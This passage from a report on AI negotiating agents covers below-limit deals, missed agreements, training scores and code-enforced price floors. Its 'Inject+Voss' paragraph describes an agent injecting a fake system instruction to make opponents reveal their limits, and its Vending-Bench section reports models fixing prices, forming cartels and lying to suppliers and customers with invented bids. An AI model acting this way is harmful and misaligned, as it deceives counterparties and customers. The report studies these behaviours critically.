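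These overpayments were within budget, but many were probably still worse for the buyer than walking away. Suppose a buyer has $1,200 for a phone that any shop will sell her for $1,000. Paying $1,100 leaves her $100 worse off than walking away and buying from a shop, and an agent that checks the price only against her budget will not notice.

Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts. The average discount from the retail price differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the best and worst results. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price must get a discount to stay within it. But buyers with budgets at or above the retail price were still supposed to get the lowest price they could. Zhu and colleagues found that these buyers tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within their budget. Closing bias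 could explain this, but the agent could also be misreading the budget as the price its principal is happy to pay.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have done better in some tests. The strongest models in Liang and Xu's supply-contract study, for example, made no losing deals. But the age of the models can't explain all the differences between studies. GPT-5.4-Mini is much newer than any model Zhu and colleagues tested, yet without reasoning it made below-limit deals far more often than Qwen2.5-7B did.

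### Why the tests disagree

Of the possible explanations, a lack of reasoning has the most direct evidence. Sarker and colleagues ran Grok and GPT-5.4-Mini with and without reasoning on the same games, using the same instructions. Without reasoning, Grok's below-limit deals rose from none of 83 to 61 of 133, and GPT-5.4-Mini's rose from 28 of 191 to 135 of 199. Since the study turned reasoning off for all five parties at once, the proposers may also have put worse deals to the vote, though a voter still had to accept each bad deal.

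The two models seem to have gone wrong in different ways. When voting on proposals that were better for them than walking away, GPT-5.4-Mini's hard bargainers rejected 58 per cent without reasoning and 47 per cent with it. Without reasoning, the model accepted more bad deals but also refused more acceptable ones, which suggests that it had trouble telling them apart. Grok's hard bargainers rejected 63 per cent without reasoning and 81 per cent with it, so Grok was readier to accept both good and bad deals without reasoning, which is closer to what closing bias would look like. Some of these refusals were sensible attempts to get a better deal, so the percentages are only a rough guide to error.

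Whether an agent has to calculate a deal's value may also matter. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini broke its limit only when it had to account for shipping and other costs, but that version of the task also differed in other ways, so it only partly tests the effect of the calculation.

A voting experiment in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) provides further support. Copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represented three groups. Each voter was told what its group would get from the offer and what it would get without a deal, so it didn't have to calculate either. Across two experiments, 165 offers would have left one group worse off, and that group's representative voted against every one. The version Ali used answers without extended reasoning, so a model may not need it to reject losing offers when the values are calculated for it. However, Ali chose this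 model partly because it passed a screening test that included rejecting losing offers. A better test would give TASMAN's voters the total value of each proposal and see whether they still made deals below their limits.

Instructions that praise agreement may lead agents to accept bad deals, but this is still conjecture. Such instructions aren't enough on their own, because Gemini and Grok with reasoning had the same ones in TASMAN and made no below-limit deals. They aren't necessary either, since the buyers in the study by Zhu and colleagues had no similar encouragement and some still went over budget. They might still lead a model to accept a deal when it is uncertain about its calculations. Sarker and colleagues' totals don't separate the deal-makers' votes from the hard bargainers', and nobody has rerun the games without the encouragement.

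Measurement errors could account for a small part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to judge from each conversation whether the buyer had accepted and at what price. If GPT-4o mistook a passing remark for an acceptance, it would have recorded a breach that never happened. A few such mistakes would noticeably change a rate of 0.36 per cent, but they are unlikely to explain a rate of 11.76 per cent.

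### Good deals that fail

Every TASMAN game had at least seven deals that would have left all four honest parties at least as well off as walking away. Gemini and Grok with reasoning still failed to agree in more than half of their games. Some missed deals are unavoidable when limits are private, but in many of these games an honest party proposed one of the good deals and it failed because one hard bargainer voted no along with the saboteur. When agents kept scores of how much they trusted each other, this happened in around 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games and up to 48 per cent of Grok's.

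The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur by then, but in only 0.8 per cent of these cases did it write in its private notes that the saboteur's refusal made its own vote decisive. Hard bargainers had orders to hold out for more, so their refusals aren't evidence that the models are naturally stubborn.

Agents missed fewer of these deals when they used information better. In a second set of games, with three deal-makers and one hard bargainer, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok's agents trust scores for the parties. They also advised the agents that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best available, and that waiting for a persistent blocker could leave them worse off. Grok's deal rate rose from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent with two of the three methods of scoring trust, and the honest parties' average surplus rose by more than 40 per cent. With the same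 advice but an identical score for every party, the deal rate was only 49 per cent, so the improvement came mainly from knowing whom to settle with rather than from general encouragement to settle. Gemini gained less, although it was better at identifying the saboteur in most versions of the test.

In Ali's games, good deals failed before anyone could vote on them. The second representative asked for a plan, then the first chose which plan to put to a single vote that had to be unanimous. The table gives the payoffs in one game.

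| Plan | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second representative | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered by the first representative | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second representative rightly voted no because the offer would have left its group nine points worse off. The first representative made the mistake, and its own group got 41 points when the other compromise would have given it 57. The first representative could see all the payoffs, so private information does not explain the mistake.

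Ali played 60 such games twice, once with an extra line stating how many groups would gain from each plan. Both versions included a reminder to the proposer that an offer needed three yes votes. The number of games ending in a deal that benefited everyone rose from 6 without the extra line to 31 with it, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 18.8 to 58.5). All 37 of these offers passed, and the other 83 offers, each of which would have harmed one group, failed.

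The help only brought the proposer up to chance. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so picking one at random would have produced about 30 good offers. Offering whatever the second representative had requested would have produced 60. Ali also points out that the proposer may have learned to pick a plan marked "3" without reasoning about the votes.

Making the voters more agreeable would have been the wrong remedy here, because it would have raised the deal rate by turning 83 justified refusals into below-limit deals. Ali found something similar when GPT-4.1 played two versions of each of 12 games under two voting rules. Majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, and each of those deals harmed one group. Unanimity passed only two, and both benefited everyone. Under majority voting, a principal can therefore lose from a deal that its own agent voted against.

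Some negotiations in the study by Zhu and colleagues reached the 30-round limit with no deal and no explicit refusal. Often the buyer kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price. These deadlocks were most common for weaker buyers with small budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. A deadlock loses a good deal if the buyer should have accepted the seller's lowest price, but not if that price was above the buyer's budget, because the buyer should have left anyway. Qwen2.5-7B also went over budget most often, so it seems to have been bad at recognising both when to accept and when to leave.

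### The case for an agreeable agent

One could argue that a few below-limit deals are worth accepting if the agent misses far fewer good ones, and TASMAN partly supports this. GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning made 28 below-limit deals and Gemini made none, but the honest parties' average surplus was almost twice as high with GPT-5.4-Mini because Gemini missed more than half of the possible deals. Between these two agents, a principal who cared only about average surplus should have chosen GPT-5.4-Mini, even though it sometimes broke its limit.

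The MIT negotiation competition provides the most extensive evidence for this view. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came mainly from the instructions people wrote. The researchers had another model rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness about one's own interests). Warmer agents reached more deals in all four exercises. MIT Sloan reports that "The Art of the Deal", the ruthless agent that others kept walking away from, also struggled to claim value.

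The results differ when failed talks are excluded. The table shows the change in value claimed associated with 50 extra points of warmth, controlling for dominance.

| Exercise | Average deal rate | Counting failed talks | Completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a used table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 |
| Price of a used chair | 68% | +$3 | −$1 |
| Employment contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points |
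| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached a deal more often. Their deals had slightly worse terms, although the $1 difference for the chair could easily be due to chance. More dominant agents got better prices for the chair without a significant change in their deal rate. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* also reports that aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms, but it found they were more likely to end with no deal. Warmth explained at most about 1 per cent of the variation in results, so a friendlier tone alone is unlikely to help a principal much.

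Giving up a little on price to save a deal is sensible when failing to reach one is much worse, as it was in the competition. In the employment exercise, the two sides together averaged about 4,300 points with a deal and only 1,000 without one, so an agent had little to lose by agreeing readily. The car owner's position is different because four out of five bids are below her $11,400 limit. An agent that accepted the first bid would leave her with an average of $10,440 after a week's waiting costs, $960 less than if it had kept to her limit. An agreeable agent's value therefore depends on how often the offers it receives are worth accepting, which the competition doesn't show for other markets.

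An agent can also be warm without accepting less. "Therapist 2.0", which combined rapport with firm bargaining, did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its walk-away threshold before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Walsh reports that warmth was not enough unless the agent also advocated somewhat for its own side. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, added that warmth may matter less against an opponent with very poor alternatives, who may stay even if the agent is cold.

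An agent that is too obliging can also give away its limit. "Inject+Voss", one of the competition's best agents at claiming value, sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one, and falsely promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Many opponents complied, and it used their answers against them. They could have kept their limits private and been just as friendly.

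DeepSeek's results in TASMAN also suggest that principals don't have to choose between missed deals and broken limits. It reached a deal in 94.5 per cent of its games, and only one of those 189 deals was below a party's limit. Its average surplus was the highest of the six, ahead of the more agreeable GPT-5.4-Mini and the more cautious Gemini.

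## Training an agent to treat walking away as a proper outcome

Some of the agents in these tests closed nearly every good deal and refused nearly every bad one, so a developer can reasonably train an agent to do both. Developers can start by changing how the agent is scored, but that alone isn't enough.

### Scoring the gain over walking away

The basic change is to score a seller's deal as the price minus the walk-away value (p − w) and a refusal as zero, with no bonus for reaching agreement. This removes the reward for closing at a loss. However, a model that starts out losing $100 per negotiation can then raise its score to zero by leaving every negotiation at the first message, which gives it no practice at bargaining.

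Liu and colleagues' seller, which dealt with three buyers at once, started in roughly this position. Its average score was −0.27, where a sale at list price scores 1, largely because it went below its own cost in about a quarter of its practice negotiations. Within 12 training steps it had almost stopped doing so but was still selling in 46 per cent of negotiations, so it was not simply refusing every deal.

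Over the next 18 steps the agent's deal rate rose to 62 per cent, but at prices barely above cost, because it concentrated on whichever buyer was closest to agreeing. Its prices improved substantially only after that. A developer who had stopped training at step 30 would have had an agent that seemed to have a closing bias, although the score included no reward for closing a deal.

### Two tested scores that include credit for closing

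Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, tried to improve buyers by putting a score into their instructions and telling them to maximise it. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, used the same formula under a new name, MERIT, and tested it in AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets. The score is

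1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

CS is the buyer's surplus as a share of the bargaining range. NP is the drop from the seller's first price as a share of the gap between that price and the seller's cost. AR is the similarity between the product bought and the product wanted. When only one product is for sale, AR is always 1, so every purchase earns 1.10 points whatever the price, while a failed negotiation scores zero.

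In one of their examples, a camera costs the seller $400, the seller first asks for $550, and the buyer's limit is $500. The formula in the agents' instructions gives these scores:

| Result | Buyer's gain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase at $450 | $50 | 2.20 |
| Purchase at $500 | $0 | 1.40 |
| Purchase at $550 | −$50 | 0.60 |
| No deal | $0 | 0 |

A buyer that only maximised this score would pay the full asking price, $50 over its limit, rather than leave. The buyers had a separate instruction to quit rather than exceed their budget, but the scoring instructions also told them to avoid a failed deal. Neither version of the score rewards a justified exit. In the 2025 study, no exit could have been justified, because the seller's cost was below the buyer's budget for all 36 products.

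Oh and colleagues chose the weights to match human judgements. People read pairs of negotiations and picked the one better for the buyer, and the formula predicted their choices better than profit alone did. But when both negotiations in a pair were about the same product, AR was equal and cancelled out, so its weight comes from comparisons between the wanted camera and a substitute. The weight reflects how much people care about getting the right product and doesn't show how much they would overpay to avoid leaving with nothing.

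The method improved results. In 2025, GPT-4o's average score as a buyer of single products rose from 1.12 to 1.61, and its deal rate also rose. The 2026 study also reports profit, so readers can check the gains without relying on the score. The table shows the average profit per attempt, counting failures as zero, with the deal rate in brackets. The fixed schedule raises the buyer's offer in equal steps from half its budget to all of it.

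| Buyer | Ordinary instructions | Fixed schedule | MERIT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.5 (99.6%) | $25.1 (50.4%) | $30.7 (99.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $14.4 (100%) | $6.3 (12.2%) | $24.1 (99.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.1 (99.8%) | $40.6 (67.1%) | $19.6 (99.8%) |

All three models earned more with the MERIT instructions at almost the same deal rate, so they were getting better prices. Sonnet 4.5 earned twice as much from the fixed schedule, although a third of its negotiations failed. GPT-5.1 also earned slightly more from the schedule than with ordinary instructions, but its MERIT score was much lower, 1.42 compared with 1.85. Someone choosing between the two by MERIT score would have picked the ordinary instructions, which earned less, because they closed twice as many deals.

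The improvement may not require the credit for closing. In the 2025 study, Oh and colleagues also tried instructions with no score that only asked the buyer to estimate the seller's lowest price and flexibility before each move. GPT-4o then averaged 1.64, about the same as with the score.

### Practice on deals that should fail

Even with correct scoring, an agent learns little about walking away unless some practice negotiations call for it. Suppose the car owner's agent faces two kinds of buyer. One makes a final offer of $11,800, $400 above her minimum, and the other stops at $11,000, $400 below it. The table compares an agent that accepts every final offer, one that accepts only the $11,800 offers, and one that refuses all the $11,000 offers but also half of the $11,800 offers.

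| Share of buyers who offer $11,800 | Always closes | Exits correctly | Exits too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400 | $400 | $200 |
| 90% | $320 | $360 | $180 |
| 50% | $0 | $200 | $100 |
| 10% | −$320 | $40 | $20 |

An agent that exits correctly does at least as well as one that always closes or one that exits too often. Which of the other two does better depends on the share of buyers who make good offers. Always closing does better when that share is above two-thirds, and exiting too often does better when it is below. The share also determines which mistake training corrects. When 90 per cent of buyers make good offers, always closing costs only $40 per negotiation compared with the correct policy, so training puts little pressure on the agent to stop. When 10 per cent do, exiting too often costs only $20. At two-thirds, both mistakes cost $133.

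A developer could therefore choose a balanced mix even if the real market is different, but the model may learn the proportions along with the skill. If only one practice buyer in fifty can be talked up to $11,800, another round of talks gains $8 on average and costs $10, so the agent learns to leave after one low bid. In a market where two buyers in five would go to $11,800, it would give up about $150 each time it did this.

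Practice also needs cases close to the limit. If every hopeless buyer stops at $10,000 and every good one goes to $12,400, a model can get a perfect score by leaving whenever the bids stay below $11,000, without using the owner's limit. It would then turn down acceptable bids for an owner whose limit was $10,500. A better exercise repeats the same conversation, ending in an offer of $11,300, for one owner with a limit of $11,400 and another with a limit of $11,200. Because only the limit differs, an agent has to use it to get both right. Each mistake costs just $100, so the model may learn these cases last.

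The single-seller study by Liu and colleagues included products with no bargaining range, where no deal was possible. Training raised the buyer's average score from 0.02 to 0.83 when a deal was possible, and from −0.44 towards zero when it was not. Learning to refuse impossible deals evidently did not teach the buyer to abandon difficult ones. When it faced a seller with orders to refuse almost every offer, which can easily be mistaken for an impossible deal, it still bought in 40 per cent of negotiations, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. It went over budget in only 1.2 per cent, down from 37 per cent before training.

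### An action for leaving

An agent that has no action for ending a negotiation can refuse a deal only by rejecting offers until time runs out. Liu and colleagues gave their buyer one action for rejecting an offer and waiting for another, and a separate one for ending the talks. A negotiation without a deal scored zero, whoever ended it. This scoring is right in financial terms, because the principal is left with the same alternative in every case.

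But it makes the results harder to interpret. In impossible negotiations, the buyer scored zero whether it quit or kept making low offers until the seller left or the six rounds ran out. The researchers take the rise in its scores towards zero as evidence that it learned to quit, but it may have kept making low offers instead, and impossible negotiations did tend to last longer than possible ones. To tell the two apart, a developer has to record who ended each negotiation and whether a deal was possible, as TERMS-Bench does for impossible negotiations.

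The record also distinguishes two faults that both lower the deal rate. An agent that walks away from good buyers is giving up too soon, and more patience would help. If good buyers are the ones walking away, the agent may be asking for too much, and more patience could make that worse.

Paying a bonus for leaving would be a mistake. A $200 bonus would raise the car agent's effective limit from $11,400 to $11,600, because the agent would score more by leaving than by accepting any deal that gains the owner less than $200. It is safer to charge the agent what each round of delay costs the owner. If a round costs $5, leaving hopeless talks after two rounds instead of six saves $20. Too high a charge would bring back the pressure to settle quickly.

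### When the alternative is uncertain

In most of this practice, the agent knows exactly what walking away is worth. A real owner might instead have a second buyer coming tomorrow, with an even chance of paying $12,000. If that buyer doesn't, the owner is back to $11,400. Her walk-away value today is the average, $11,700, so the agent should refuse an offer of $11,600.

Half the time she will end up with $11,400, and the refusal will look like a $200 mistake. A developer who scores the agent on the actual result will therefore penalize half of these correct refusals. These errors cancel out over enough practice negotiations, but in an invented negotiation the developer knows the odds and can score the refusal at its average value of $11,700 from the start.

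The alternative should also change during some negotiations, for example when the owner tells the agent about a new bid. But this may teach the agent to revise its limit whenever anyone mentions the market, including a buyer who claims that car prices have collapsed. Some practice buyers should therefore make false claims that don't change the correct limit.

TERMS-Bench would need changes before it could teach an agent to treat walking away as a proper outcome. It sets the value of no deal at zero, and Zhang and colleagues' rules allow each side's offers to move only towards the other's, so an agent that received a better bid halfway through could not raise its price.

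The closest tested case is a seller with several buyers, because the seller's alternative to a deal with one buyer is to try another whose budget is hidden. Liu and colleagues gave the seller seven messages to divide among three buyers, with at most three for any one buyer. One buyer had a low budget, one a medium and one a high, but all three opened at 25 to 30 per cent of the list price, so the seller could learn little from the first bids. The seller could leave one conversation, test another buyer and come back.

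After training, the agent sold to the buyer with the highest budget in 99.5 per cent of its deals. GPT-5.1 with reasoning wrote to more of the buyers but sold to the one with the highest budget in only 38 per cent of its deals. General-purpose models seldom sold to the buyer with the lowest budget, and their usual mistake was selling to the one with the middle budget.

In a harder test with five buyers, new budgets and no control over the opening bids, the trained seller closed 71 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 95 per cent for GPT-5.1. It still did better for its principal overall, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.40, because it got much better prices. But GPT-5.1's deal rate shows that nearly all of these negotiations could have ended in a sale, so the trained seller was choosier than it needed to be and missed about a quarter of the possible deals.

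### Finding out what walking away is worth

All of these studies gave the agent its limit, but the car owner may not know hers. If the agent asks for her minimum, she may name the price she hopes for or the price she paid.

A better question is what she will do if this buyer leaves. If she will advertise again, the agent needs to know what offers she already has, what keeping the car for another week costs her, and whether she has a deadline. It can estimate the likely bids from recent sales of similar cars. It can then check the minimum price it calculates by asking, for example, whether she would take $11,000 today from a buyer who won't come back. If she says yes but the agent calculated a minimum of $11,400, either the estimate is wrong or she has left something out, perhaps that she needs the money this month.

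The owner loses money whether the agent sets her limit too low or too high. In the earlier search model, she receives one bid a week. If the agent uses $11,100 instead of $11,400, a third of its sales will fall below her true limit, by $150 on average, costing her $50 per car. If it uses $11,700, she loses $150 per car, as in the commission example, because the agent turns down on average one bid that she should have taken.

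A walk-away price that is too high does more damage than one that is too low, because the agent applies it again to every new buyer, whereas a sale at too low a price happens only once. The gap widens quickly as the error grows. For example, an error of $400 costs the owner $80 if the price is too low and $400 if it is too high. When the owner is unsure of the right price and can keep searching, the agent should therefore lean slightly towards a lower one.

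In a single negotiation with a fixed alternative, an agent has no such reason to lean either way. If all final offers between $9,000 and $12,000 are equally likely, a $300 error in either direction costs $15 on average.

### Agents told to maximise money

An agent can raise its surplus by bargaining better or by lying. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne. It offered $30 and told the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. Before training, the same model had announced its maximum budget and paid all of it, so its principal did better after training. Lawyers are generally allowed to bluff like this about what a client will accept, but agents have gone further when told to care only about money.

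The best-known examples come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on its office shop. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version includes dishonest or difficult suppliers, and each model's score is the average of five runs. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the instruction to the model: "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance."

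In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017, compared with the $5,478 that Gemini 3 Pro had earned. Andon Labs, as quoted by Inc., reported that Claude had colluded on prices, taken advantage of a desperate competitor, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds.

Later models varied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May, reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often, but had dropped the other practices and earned less. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, reports that deceptive negotiating had returned. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower", and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock in order to control the rival's prices. In other Andon Labs simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

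Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182 in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* links that result to invented supplier bids, broken agreements with rivals and ignored complaints. But TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the $11,182 came from runs without competitors, and that this behaviour occurred in a separate contest between models. Opus 5 finished that contest with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's total of about $7,400. GPT-5.6 Sol itself proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The reports therefore establish that the models deceived others, but not that they earned more by doing so.

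Andon Labs runs real machines where AI agents set prices and choose suppliers, seven of them by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), but the cartels and invented bids described here all come from simulations. "Whatever it takes" is also an unusually permissive order. The models had not been trained on this score, so the results are evidence about instructions rather than about training on surplus.

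The false quotes matter most for an agent trained to walk away. A rival bid is the best evidence that a negotiator can do without the deal, so an agent that gains from having a good alternative can also gain from inventing one. In every AgoraBench market except the simplest, Oh and colleagues told the agents that they could be "deceptive or cunning". With a single product, four of the five models tested as buyers scored higher under those rules. Oh and colleagues warn that tuning agents in such conditions could teach them to lie.

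### Honesty and fairness as constraints

A developer could subtract a penalty from the agent's score for each lie it catches, but lying can still raise the score on average. Suppose an invented bid would get $300 more for the car, and the developer's checks catch one lie in ten. The agent still gains from lying unless the penalty is above $3,000. Doubling the share of lies caught would deter the agent as much as doubling the penalty. In a simulated market, a program can compare any rival bid the agent mentions with the bids that exist, but it will have more trouble checking a vague claim such as "there's been a lot of interest".

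When an agent broke its price limit in a practice negotiation, Liu and colleagues ended the negotiation and gave the agent the worst possible score. A developer could treat a false statement of fact the same way. But if the checks wrongly flag true statements, the agent may stop mentioning real rival bids, and its principal will lose a legitimate advantage. The agent must also learn that honesty doesn't require answering every question, so it can decline to reveal its principal's limit without lying about it.

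Fairness is harder to add, because the usual method changes the limit. Suppose the developer adds 20 per cent of the buyer's gain to the agent's score, and the buyer's limit is $12,400. The score for a sale at price p is then

(p − 11,400) + 0.2 × (12,400 − p)

which is above zero whenever p is above $11,150. The agent will now accept up to $250 less than walking away is worth to the owner, so the developer has brought back below-limit deals in the name of fairness.

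Rules about conduct avoid this, because an agent can be forbidden to lie, threaten or fix prices with other sellers and still refuse anything under $11,400. Some cases will remain difficult, such as a buyer who needs a car by tonight and would pay far too much. The owner can lower her price for that buyer, as she did for her neighbour, but the agent should leave that choice to her and follow it.

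## Limits, rival offers and approval kept outside the model

The car owner can't retrain the model behind her agent, and she probably can't find out how its developer scored it. But the company that runs the agent can take some decisions away from the model. Ordinary code can enforce her limit, choose prices and track rival offers, and she can approve the final deal herself. To varying degrees, these protections work even if the model is biased towards closing a deal.

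### A floor the model cannot cross

Suppose the company stores the owner's limit of $11,400 where the model can't change it. To make or accept an offer, the model has to fill in a form with the buyer's name, the price and any extras. The company's code subtracts the cost of the extras from the price. If the result is below $11,400, the code sends nothing to the buyer, and the model has to try another price or leave. Otherwise the code sends the offer or acceptance and records it. The code has to check offers as well as acceptances, because a buyer could immediately accept an offer of $11,000.

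| What the model tries to do | Effect on the owner | Code's response |
|---|---|---|
| Accept $11,000 | Loses $400 | Blocks it |
| Accept $11,500 and pay for a $300 repair | Loses $200 | Blocks it |
| Accept $11,400 from a buyer who would pay $12,000 | Gains nothing, but could have gained up to $600 | Allows it |
| Refuse a final offer of $11,800 | Misses a gain of $400 | Allows it |

The check can stop deals below the owner's limit because this requires only the owner's figures. Identifying $11,400 as a low price would also require knowing how much the buyer was willing to pay.

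In the seller experiment by Liu and colleagues, a price floor set at cost would have prevented losses but still allowed poor deals. In one example, an untrained model was selling a pushchair accessory with a cost of $18.75 and a list price of $34.99. It wrote to only one buyer and sold the item for $19.00, although another buyer had a budget of $40.11. The floor would have allowed this sale because the price was 25 cents above cost. GPT-5.1 with reasoning captured on average only 18 per cent of the gap between cost and list price, but a coded floor would not have improved any of its deals because it never went below cost in 256 negotiations. The floor would have helped Llama-3.3-70B much more, because that model went below cost in 36 per cent of its negotiations.

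The code also needs a reliable way to read the price. Liang and Xu had their agents submit formal offers alongside their messages so that a program could check the terms. They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversation to identify the final deal, with a rule-based search as a backup. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a company enforcing a limit shouldn't rely on a second language model's reading of the conversation when it could take the price from the formal offer.

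The model's messages can still cause problems. If the form lists $11,500 but the model writes "you can have it for $11,000", the buyer may treat that as a promise. The code should therefore hold back any message whose price doesn't match the form.

### Letting code choose the price

Code can prevent some cheap deals if it also decides what to ask for. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) built a negotiator that chose the price separately from the wording. It translated each incoming message into a short label, such as "propose 150", chose a reply in the same form, and then found suitable words for it. They trained it on 6,682 conversations in which online workers haggled over items from real Craigslist listings.

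In one version, a learned model selected the type of reply and fixed rules set the price. The rules put each counteroffer halfway between the two sides' latest proposals. The system rejected any offer worse than its bottom line and accepted any other.

The researchers then had people bargain with each system. A deal scored 1 at the system's own target price and 0 at the midpoint between the list price and the buyer's target. The version with pricing rules averaged 0.23, while a model that had learned to negotiate word by word averaged −0.32. Both reached agreement 75 per cent of the time. For a used television listed at $275, with a buyer's target of $192, a buyer with those scores would pay about $224 and $247 respectively. He and colleagues note that the word-based model agreed quickly because phrases like "deal" are common in negotiations, much as Lewis and colleagues had found with their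 network.

However, under the rule for accepting offers, an agent with a bottom line of $11,400 would accept $11,400 from the buyer who would pay $12,000. Baarslag and colleagues, who study automated negotiation, have examined stricter rules. One accepts an offer only if it is at least as good as the one the agent was about to make. If the owner's agent was about to ask for $11,900, it would turn down $11,400 and ask for $11,900. Near a deadline, the agent needs a more lenient rule, or it will miss deals. When He and colleagues instead trained the part that chose the replies to get the best price, it got its full target on average but closed only 22 per cent of negotiations, because it would not make concessions.

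In 2024, Xia and colleagues applied the same separation to large language models. A fixed schedule set the buyers' offers, the model put them into words, and the buyers made more deals and higher profits. The fixed schedule that Oh and colleagues tested in 2026 was less reliable. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made DeepSeek-V3.2 lose most of its deals.

*TERMS-Bench* uses the same separation for its simulated counterpart, whose language model is instructed to repeat the price exactly and add no new information.

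This arrangement also helps keep the owner's limit secret, because a model that only writes messages doesn't need it. A buyer who learns that the owner will accept $11,400 has little reason to offer more. If they would otherwise have split the range equally at $11,900, the disclosure costs her $500. Some buyers in *The Automated but Risky Game* also revealed their budgets. Hiding the limit from a model that still chooses the prices is less secure, because the model can infer the limit from which offers the code rejects.

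### A limit that changes with the offers

A fixed floor is right only while the owner's alternatives stay the same. Li, Giampapa and Sycara showed in 2006 how an automated negotiator could account for other offers when setting its reservation price. In their experiments, negotiators did best when they considered both the offers they already had and those that might arrive later.

Suppose the agent is bargaining with Buyer A when Buyer B offers $11,800, open until 6 p.m. Past sales suggest a 90 per cent chance that B will actually pay. If B backs out, the owner can go back to waiting for weekly bids, which is worth $11,400 to her. Her walk-away value in the talks with A is now

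0.9 × 11,800 + 0.1 × 11,400 = $11,760

so the code should raise the floor for A from $11,400 to $11,760. If it doesn't, the agent may accept $11,700 from A, which is $60 less than walking away is worth. At 6 p.m., if B's offer has lapsed, the floor has to come back down. A floor still at $11,760 would make the agent refuse a final offer of $11,700 from A, and the owner would miss a gain of $300.

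The code should change the floor only in response to recorded offers, their expiry or the owner's instructions. If the floor depended on the model's own estimate of B's reliability, a bias towards closing with A might lead the model to rate B as unlikely to pay, which would lower the floor. The code also has to stop the agent from making binding offers to both buyers at once, because if both accepted, the owner would have to break one of the agreements.

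Attracting more buyers also raises the walk-away value. If the owner in the earlier search model received three bids a week instead of one, at the same weekly cost, and could compare them before choosing, her critical price would rise to about $11,640. She would also wait about three weeks on average instead of five. But she benefits only if her agent waits to compare the bids.

### Taking the first offer

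Many agents don't wait for rival offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, developed mainly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors. The agents search, ask businesses questions, receive proposals and pay. A purchase is worth twice the average price of the requested items if it meets every requirement and nothing otherwise, so an agent that buys the wrong meal loses its customer the whole price.

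Agents chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. GPT-4.1 considered later proposals most often, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first 60 per cent of the time and the third only 13 per cent. The agents were instructed to maximise the customer's gain, so the market didn't reward them for settling early.

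If the competing proposals were equally good, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. But in a separate experiment, the customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so more of the early proposals were poor. The extra text may also have confused the models.

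Agents seem to compare better when they see the options together. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models thousands of choices between real New York hotels, with the prices and features side by side. Five small models picked the first hotel listed 88 to 100 per cent of the time. The other 23 passed this test, although some showed almost no preference between the hotels. This suggests a simple protection, which is to have code collect proposals until a set time and then show them to the model together. It still needs testing in a market where later offers are sometimes better.

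An agent that compares offers may still choose differently from the way its principal would. On identical tasks, the average price of the chosen hotels ranged from $247 a night with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini. The more expensive hotels may have been worth the money to some travellers. But Kireyev estimates that, at a typical price of $250, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for an extra point of review score, while the smallest model in its family would pay $500. A travel company that switched to that smaller model to save money could change what its customers buy, even if every booking stayed within their budgets.

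Contacting more people doesn't guarantee a better deal either. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 wrote to an average of 2.94 of the three buyers with reasoning and 1.74 without it. With reasoning, it got better prices but was slightly less likely to sell to the buyer with the highest budget.

### What payment authorisations record

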